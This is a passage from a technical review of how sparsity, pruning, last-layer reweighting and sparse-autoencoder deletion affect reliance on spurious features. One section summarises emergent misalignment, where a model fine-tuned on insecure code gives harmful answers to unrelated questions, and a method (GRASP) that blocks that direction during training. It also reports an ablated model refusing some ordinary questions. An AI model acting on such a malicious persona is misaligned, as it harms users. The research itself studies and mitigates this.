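Nothing in the explanation involves sparsity. The learning rate could affect robustness and compressibility separately, and two observations suggest that it does. At some learning rates, accuracy and prunability had improved but the activations had not yet become sparser. Barsbey and colleagues conclude that sparse activations are a later effect of large learning rates, not the reason the networks generalise better. They also separated robustness from compressibility by combining several trained networks into one "model soup", which usually means averaging their weights.

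### When sparse features generalise worse

Sparsity can also hurt a network on data like its training data. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini et al., 2022) compared two ways of training fully connected networks. In lazy training, the starting weights are large and the network's internal features hardly change. When the starting weights are small, the network learns new features and tends to end up relying on a limited number of distinct neurons. Lazy training gave lower test errors on standard image datasets.

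Petrini and colleagues attribute this to smoothness. Slightly bending or stretching a picture of a shoe does not change what it shows, so a good classifier's output should hardly change either. A sum of a few ReLU neurons has sharp bends, while lazy training produces a smoother function. For artificial data, they calculated how fast the error falls as the number of samples, n, grows. If the target is very smooth and the inputs lie on a sphere in five dimensions, the error falls as n^−2.5 with one type of lazy training and n^−1.75 with feature learning. Ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of about 316 in the first case and 56 in the second. Learning sparse features is instead an advantage when the label depends on only a few directions in the input.

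These experiments had no spurious features, but they suggest a risk that sparsity could make a model rely on them more. A core feature such as an animal's shape spreads over many pixels and varies smoothly, while a spurious cue such as a metal token on an X-ray can be small and sharp. A network that favours a few sharp features might represent the cue more easily.

The paper also points out that L2 penalties can encourage sparsity in ReLU networks. Suppose a neuron has input weights of length w and an output weight of a. Multiplying one and dividing the other by the same positive factor doesn't change the predictions, so training can reduce the L2 penalty ½(w² + a²) this way until w and |a| are equal. The penalty then equals w|a|, which acts as an L1 penalty on the neuron's overall strength and can remove whole neurons. This may partly explain why the L2 penalty also improved prunability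 in the experiments on learning rates.

### What pruning does to shortcuts

Developers often make a network sparse by pruning it, or setting its less important weights to zero, so that it takes less compute to run. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) pruned BERT while training it on MNLI. They then tested it on HANS, where word overlap no longer predicts whether one sentence implies another.

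| Weights removed | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| 20% | 84.4% | 55.5% |
| 40% | 84.0% | 54.7% |
| 60% | 83.4% | 52.8% |
| 70% | 81.8% | 52.2% |

Removing 60% of the weights lowered accuracy by less than one point on MNLI but by seven points on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. The accuracy gap between MNLI examples that shortcuts can solve and harder ones also grew, from 16.1 points with 40% of the weights removed to 22.7 points with 85% removed. The effect was weaker on a fact-checking task, where removing 60% of the weights lowered accuracy by one to two points on two test sets designed to defeat shortcuts and did not lower it on the ordinary test set.

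A loss of capacity would explain the results at least as well as sparsity does. Du and colleagues also trained a smaller dense model with 66 million weights, about as many as BERT has left after 40% are pruned. It scored 81.6% on MNLI and 52.2% on HANS, and the pruned model beat it on both. Other training choices matter too, since Ravuru and Srivastava's unpruned BERT scored only about 52% on HANS.

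Earlier studies of pruning and robustness have conflicting results. *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models* (2022) found that sparsity could make language models more robust to altered text, and notes that this contradicts several other papers. However, handling altered text is different from handling data where a spurious feature no longer predicts the label, and a model could improve at one while getting worse at the other.

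Recent work suggests a similar problem with stereotypes in larger language models. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) tested models on questions about people that gave too little information to answer, so the right choice was "unknown". After a method called Wanda removed 70% of Gemma's weights, the model chose "unknown" 34% of the time, down from 93%. Random guessing among three options would give about the same rate, so this figure alone could just reflect a damaged model. But at 50% sparsity, Mistral-7B gave the stereotyped answer to 62% of the questions about age, nearly twice the rate for guessing. Removing randomly chosen weights instead left the models close to guessing in every category. Careful pruning apparently preserved the stereotypes better than the ability to recognise that a question had no answer.

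Average accuracy can hide such changes. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) removed whole layers from the speech recogniser Whisper, whose word error rate was already 27.2% for Black speakers and 13.7% for Asian speakers. Removing two layers lowered the overall error rate from 21.6% to 21.1%, but the gaps between ethnic groups and between genders widened as more layers were removed. Removing layers makes a network smaller, but not sparser in the usual sense.

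### Pruning with a different goal

Pruning can also reduce reliance on a spurious feature if the weights to remove are chosen for that purpose. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) looks for a smaller network inside a trained one, using a training objective that draws together examples of the same class from different clusters. On CelebA, where the model had to predict hair colour and the spurious feature was gender, accuracy on the worst group was highest when 40% to 50% of the weights were removed. Average accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% were removed, after which both average and worst-group accuracy fell. In *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), smaller networks extracted from ordinary trained ones outperformed the originals on unbiased versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10 when the spurious feature matched the label in 95% or 98% of training images.

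The choice of what to remove may matter so much because a few neurons can strongly affect accuracy on rare groups. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) set one to three important neurons to zero and found that accuracy changed greatly for minority groups but hardly at all for the majority. Two equally sparse networks could therefore differ widely in worst-group accuracy if only one of them kept those neurons.

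### Selecting parts of the input

Sparsity can also mean that a model uses only part of each image. Zawish and Davy (2026) tested this in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, divides an image into 256 patches, and they kept only half of them. Across eight datasets, five common ways of choosing the patches produced average changes in worst-group accuracy from −7.1% to +2.3%, relative to using the whole image. A sixth method, which keeps the patches that best match a text such as "a photo of a bird", reduced worst-group accuracy by 36.7%.

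The sixth method failed because the patches that best matched the text were often not part of the object. On Waterbirds, background patches matched the text better than bird patches did, probably because certain birds usually appear near water in the captioned photographs used to train CLIP. Selecting the best-matching patches then keeps the spurious feature and discards the core one, as the lasso does when the spurious feature has the higher correlation.

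Removing the background instead helps on some datasets and hurts on others. Zawish and Davy blanked out the background with an automatic method and kept half the patches. Compared with using the whole image, worst-group accuracy rose by 25.6% on Waterbirds and by 82.5% on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with misleading surroundings. It fell by 70.0% on ImageNet-9, whose test images include objects on swapped backgrounds, and by 31.6% on average over all the datasets.

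They could partly predict which would happen by checking whether the background matched the text better than the object did. This check gave the right direction for seven of the eight datasets, which would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time. One of the seven is doubtful because worst-group accuracy was zero both before and after. Excluding it raises the probability to 6.3%, so the check needs testing on more datasets. The check also requires knowing in advance whether the suspected cue is in the background or in the object.

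## Can a shortcut be removed once its features are found?

Developers who know that a classifier relies on a spurious feature can try two remedies. Deep feature reweighting keeps all of the network's internal features but gives them new weights in the final decision. SHIFT deletes the internal features that carry the spurious information.

### Reweighting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network in the usual way, then replace its last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small dataset in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. For the cow classifier, this dataset would have equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, so the ground would not predict the label.

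The new layer has an L1 penalty. A ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer, which is a lot for a small balanced dataset, and the penalty removes features that look useful only by chance.

On unbalanced data, the same penalty can drop the core feature instead, as in the earlier example with two features. Balancing that data lowers the spurious feature's correlation with the label from 0.9 to zero and leaves the core feature's at 0.7. With enough data, the lasso then drops the spurious feature at any λ. Its prediction has a correlation of 0.7 with the label, whether or not the spurious feature is correlated with the label. Least squares on the original data gave 0.92 in training and 0.19 once that correlation was gone.

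Real networks show the same trade-off. The table gives accuracy before and after reweighting. The average weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
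| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Sagawa and colleagues' method, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group, scored 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the same four worst groups. It requires a label for the spurious feature on every training example. Reweighting requires these labels only for the small balanced set, and can use UNMASK's patterns instead.

### What the network had already learned

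Reweighting changes only the last layer, so the features that make it work must already have been in the network. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by showing Waterbirds classifiers the same birds on a plain grey background. A network trained on the standard data got 73.8% of its worst group right on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey. A network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background scored 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the other two had learned to recognize birds almost as well despite the shortcut.

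These networks had all trained on ImageNet first, and may have learned to recognise birds there. A second experiment started from random weights. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half as the easy cue, and a harder picture in its bottom half that determined the label. When the cue always matched the label in training, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. A logistic regression on their internal features could still classify the harder picture if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but did less well on photographs of cars and trucks. When the cue did not match the label in 1% or 5% of training images, the regression came close to the best possible accuracy on all three kinds of picture.

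A network can therefore learn a core feature that it barely uses, and this is much more likely when the training data contains a few exceptions to the shortcut. If the core feature is hard to learn and there are no exceptions, the network may represent too little of it for retraining the last layer to help much.

Reweighting also has less effect on preferences encoded throughout the network. A standard ImageNet classifier relied on shape rather than texture in 21.4% of images where the two conflicted. Retraining only the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

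### Is the last layer enough?

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. In this collection, nearly half of the benign cases but none of the malignant ones have a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Reweighting set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero. For lesions without a patch, it raised accuracy on malignant cases from 64% to 86% but lowered accuracy on benign cases from 94% to 78%.

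After reweighting, the patch still affected the classifier's accuracy. The classifier got 99% of malignant lesions right with a patch and 86% without one. For benign lesions, the figures were 96% and 78%. This may be because no real malignant photograph had a patch, so the researchers had to paste patches in to balance the data. The new last layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

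Le and colleagues also looked at which parts of the image activate individual neurons. The reweighting dropped neurons that responded only to the patch, but it kept some that responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. The evidence is heat maps of a few examples, and the researchers acknowledge that these maps may be inaccurate.

A different objection is that useful features may disappear before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) used a group lasso to select features from every layer, then fitted a classifier to them on balanced data. Compared with reweighting the last layer alone, this raised worst-group accuracy from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA but lowered it from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. Accuracy also rose from 67.3% to 69.7% on a skin-lesion dataset, but repeated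 runs varied by about that much. Most of the selected features came from late layers, so the last layer seems to lack only a little of the useful information.

### Deleting what a person judges irrelevant

Reweighting needs examples that break the spurious link, and sometimes there are none. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, designed SHIFT for this situation. It works on the sparse autoencoder latents of a language model, in four steps:

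1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's accuracy, and keep the ones with a large effect.
2. Have a person read texts that activate each of these latents and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If accuracy has suffered, retrain the classifier on the original data with those latents still at zero.

Marks and colleagues ran their test on short professional biographies. In the training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They trained linear classifiers to predict profession from the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They judged 55 of the 67 influential latents they found in Pythia-70M, and 43 of the 46 in Gemma-2-2B, to be irrelevant to profession, for example because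 they promoted words associated with women.

The table gives results on the balanced test set. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means no relation.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
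| Random latents deleted | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
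| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

The last row is close to what deep feature reweighting would do if male nurses and female professors were available. SHIFT with retraining came within three points of it on the worst group without seeing examples of either. Gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training data, but retraining did not bring the bias back. This is presumably because the deletions had removed most of the information about gender.

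Without retraining, SHIFT did worse than the concept bottleneck on Gemma, so the deletions had also damaged something the classifier needed. Deleting neurons was much less effective, even when balanced labels helped choose them, because the neurons that carried gender also carried profession.

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that does not require knowing the spurious feature in advance. Their test does not quite show this, because they judged the latents in a dataset they had built themselves and knew to look for gender. A stronger test would use judges who had not been told what was wrong with the data.

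### Scoring the removal

SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, turns SHIFT into a score. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains, the spurious correlation removal test trains a probe on biased data, such as biographies where gender goes with profession or product reviews where sentiment goes with the type of product. A second probe, trained to predict the spurious label, replaces the human judge. The test deletes the latents that matter most to this second probe and measures the first probe's accuracy on balanced data. The score is

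(A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base),

where A_base is the biased probe's accuracy before the deletion, A_abl its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle the accuracy it would have without the bias. A score of 1 means that the deletion recovered all the lost accuracy, and 0 means that it recovered none. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma.

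Two methods from 2026 are meant to raise the score by training better autoencoders. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, April 2026) proposes replacing a random 30% of the words or word parts in the training text with "..." and training the autoencoder on the activations for the altered text. This is meant to keep the autoencoder from merging features that usually occur together, such as a cow's shape and grass. The table shows the removal score, multiplied by 100, for different numbers of active latents (L0).

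| Model | Training | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 19.8 | 25.8 | 20.1 | 8.4 |
| Pythia-160M | Masked | 20.3 | 25.0 | 27.6 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Standard | 22.8 | 23.0 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Masked | 21.2 | 30.1 | 30.7 | 32.8 |

In May, Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrained the two directions that belong to each latent. The encoder direction e detects the feature and the decoder direction d writes it back, and aligned training forces e · d = 1. It does this by learning an unrestricted vector a and setting

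e = a + d(1 − a · d)/‖d‖².

For example, if d = (1, 0) and a = (0.4, 0.3), then e = (1, 0.3). Ignoring the offsets, a latent that writes a feature at strength 1 then reads it at strength 1. On Pythia, aligned training raised the removal score at every level of sparsity. On Gemma, standard training was slightly better up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned training was better by a growing margin above that. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when the autoencoder has to be more selective, but on Gemma it helped more at higher L0, where the autoencoder is less selective.

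It is doubtful whether these scores measure the right thing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on one autoencoder with different random seeds. Two single scores had to differ by about 3 points out of 100 for the difference to be reliable when ten latents were deleted, and by nearly 9 when 500 were deleted. If these thresholds apply here, four of the eight changes from masking exceed the lower one, and all four are improvements. Only one change exceeds the higher threshold.

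Repeated runs would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't fix the larger problem, which is that worse autoencoders can get better scores. With 500 latents deleted, the score fell as autoencoders trained for longer, and with ten deleted, it fell for two of the four that Chanin followed. On artificial data with known features, worse autoencoders scored better when many latents were deleted. Chanin concludes that nobody should use the score to evaluate autoencoders. The gains from masking and alignment may still be real, but this test is poor evidence for them. Improvements in an actual classifier would be more convincing.

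### Image classifiers with few labels

In April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues presented a simpler version for images in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They train a sparse autoencoder on the features that reach a classifier's last layer. They then calculate each latent's correlation with the presence of the spurious feature, zero out the 1% of latents with the highest correlations, and pass the reconstructed features to the original last layer.

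The table compares worst-group accuracy for this method and deep feature reweighting (DFR), with 25 or 200 labelled images from each of the four groups.

| Network and data | Untreated | DFR, 25 | DFR, 200 | Deletion, 25 | Deletion, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, skin lesions | 33.5% | 20.6% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 52.8% | 58.9% |
| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 83.6% |
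| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 58.4% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 50.3% |

Deletion did better than reweighting with ResNet50 when labels were scarce. Reweighting has to fit a new layer to 100 images, while deletion only ranks the latents. With AlexNet, an older network, reweighting was better on Waterbirds throughout and better on skin lesions with 200 labels per group. Each test group had only 100 images, so differences of a few points are weak evidence that either method is better.

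The method can also work with labels from a single class. Using 25 images of benign lesions with a patch and 25 without, it gave ResNet50 a worst-group accuracy of 74.3%. This is useful in medicine because malignant lesions with a patch may be very rare. Comparing images within one class also helps separate the shortcut from the class. The animal's shape barely varies among photographs of cows, so a latent that correlates with grass is probably not just detecting cows.

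Ahsan and colleagues found that accuracy stayed level until they had deleted more than 70% of the latents. They read this as a sign that the autoencoder separates core and spurious features, but it could also mean that the classifier needs very few of the latents, whatever they represent.

### Formatting in clinical notes

In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) deleted latents from models that read hospital discharge notes and predict whether a patient will die within 30 days. Such models can pick up on line breaks, section templates or the markers that replace names in anonymised records. A language model classified each latent three times, based on ten passages that activated it. Mu and Chen suppressed a latent only if all three runs classified it as a formatting or anonymisation artefact unrelated to mortality. They subtracted these latents from the activations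 and then fine-tuned the later layers.

The models were trained on notes from MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital. For TopK autoencoders, the table gives the AUC on new MIMIC-IV notes and on notes from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same hospital.

| Model and layer | MIMIC-IV, standard | MIMIC-IV, suppressed | MIMIC-III, standard | MIMIC-III, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.826 | 0.842 |
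| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.843 | 0.803 | 0.828 |
| Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.853 |
| Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.843 |

The gains are small, and the last row shows a slight loss. Suppression had a larger effect on the F1 score, which depends on the cutoff for predicting a death. At a fixed cutoff of 0.5, F1 improved significantly in five of eight comparisons on MIMIC-IV. When each model used its own best cutoff, none of the eight improvements was significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from more realistic predicted probabilities, not from the models getting better at identifying which patients were at risk.

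A control experiment suggests that the choice of latents matters. Suppressing artefact latents improved ClinicalBERT's predictions, while suppressing the same number of latents related to mortality made them worse. But deleting the artefacts from the text before training also worked well in some settings, with an AUC of 0.855 for ClinicalBERT at layer 11.

The transfer to MIMIC-III is an easy test, because both databases come from the same hospital and the autoencoders were trained on 120,000 notes from MIMIC-III. Mu and Chen do not present it as a test of a changed setting, and they say the method still needs to be tested at other institutions.

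### Do core and spurious features have separate units?

Deletion works cleanly only if some units carry the spurious feature and others carry the core one. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, measured this with a neuron spurious score. For each image, they mark the region b that most activates a neuron and the region m that contains the spurious feature. The score is the average over images of

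(area of b inside m) / (area of b).

Each neuron's score runs from 0, if it never depends on the coloured patch, to 1, if it depends only on the patch. In a ResNet18 trained on skin lesions, scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons in the middle of the range depended on the patch in some images and the lesion in others. Neurons in vision transformers scored lower overall, and few clearly depended on the patch alone.

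Deleting the neurons that scored above 0.7 raised the ResNet18's worst-group accuracy from 37% to only 40%. Deep feature reweighting raised it to 71%, but the average score of the neurons it kept was 0.39, almost the same as the original 0.40. Le and colleagues conclude that reweighting changes how neurons work together but does not eliminate the spurious correlation.

The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. Suppose one neuron in the cow classifier computes shape + ground and another computes shape − ground. A last layer that adds them gets 2 × shape, so it ignores the ground even though both neurons respond to it. Finding this out requires changing the ground and watching the output, because the neurons' scores don't show it. Removing the second neuron because it responds to the ground would leave only shape + ground, and the classifier would start to depend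 on the ground.

Pruning earlier layers did change what the neurons responded to. The method from *Out of Spuriousity* raised worst-group accuracy to 73% and cut the average score to 0.18. But when Le and colleagues searched the network for the connections responsible for patches and removed them, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%. Those images had no patch to mislead the network, so the removed connections must also have helped it recognise cancer.

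### Blocking a spurious direction during fine-tuning

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* for removing the correlation but keeping the feature, since the model may need the feature for other purposes. Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They suggest that the training examples teach a malicious persona along with the task.

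Their method, GRASP, needs no labels for the persona:

1. Fine-tune the model normally, and record the change ΔW in each weight matrix.
2. Find the largest single component of each change. This is a matrix uvᵀ, where the unit vector v describes what the component reads and u what it writes.
3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again, this time subtracting (uᵀgv)uvᵀ from every gradient g.

The second round of training can therefore hardly change the weights along uvᵀ, but whatever the original model had there stays in place.

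The method assumes that the persona pulls the weights in the same direction in every example, while the task spreads its pull over many directions. Let A be the average strength of the persona's pull, M the overall strength of the task's pull, and r the number of directions the task uses about equally. If u_S and v_S are the persona's true directions, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that

|u · u_S| · |v · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2M/(A√r) − noise,

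where the noise shrinks as the number of examples grows. The left side is 1 when the method has found the persona exactly. If both pulls are equally strong and the task uses 25 directions, the guarantee is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 before noise. If the task uses only one direction, it is 1 − 2 = −1. This tells us nothing, because the left side can never be negative.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the theorem doesn't cover features that don't dominate the change. But the algorithm will still find the largest component and block it, and for a narrow task that component could be the task itself. In all three of their datasets, one component was clearly larger than the rest, as the method requires. A dominant component isn't necessarily spurious, though, so someone still has to inspect it.

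GRASP worked well on the datasets chosen to test it. After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, 59.1% of a 32-billion-weight model's answers to general questions were misaligned. With GRASP, none of 800 answers were misaligned, and the model still wrote vulnerable code for 92.3% of the task's prompts, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a smaller model fine-tuned on right-leaning Reddit posts about finance, GRASP cut the shift in political opinions by more than half.

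A test with bad medical advice supports leaving the feature in place. GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5% and kept the model's score on the medical task at 2.28 out of 5. Deleting the same direction from the finished model's activations reduced misaligned answers to 0.3%, but the task score fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of 800 questions.

### Who decides what is irrelevant?

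In the medical experiment, the "task" was to give subtly wrong advice. The researchers counted wrong answers to medical questions as success and harmful answers to other questions as the spurious part. They had to make this distinction themselves, because no property of the weights determines it.

In each method, a person or a language model makes this decision. Whoever balances the data for reweighting decides which feature should stop predicting the label. In SHIFT, a person judges each latent, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people may label the same latent differently. Mu and Chen use a language model to judge the latents. Three runs agreed on whether a latent was an artefact in 88% to 93% of cases, but they could all make the same mistake because they used the same model. No clinician checked the labels. A note's layout may also reflect how ill the patient was, for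 example if staff write longer and more structured notes about complicated cases. Mu and Chen accept that such features can carry valid clinical information, and recommend expert review and separate tests on different groups of patients before any clinical use.

Deleting a feature also lowers accuracy where the spurious link still holds. If people used the Waterbirds classifier only on photographs like its training data, reweighting would raise its error rate from 1.9% to 5.8%. For the skin classifier, reweighting raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch by about 21 points and lowered it on benign ones by 17. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a clinic weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy.
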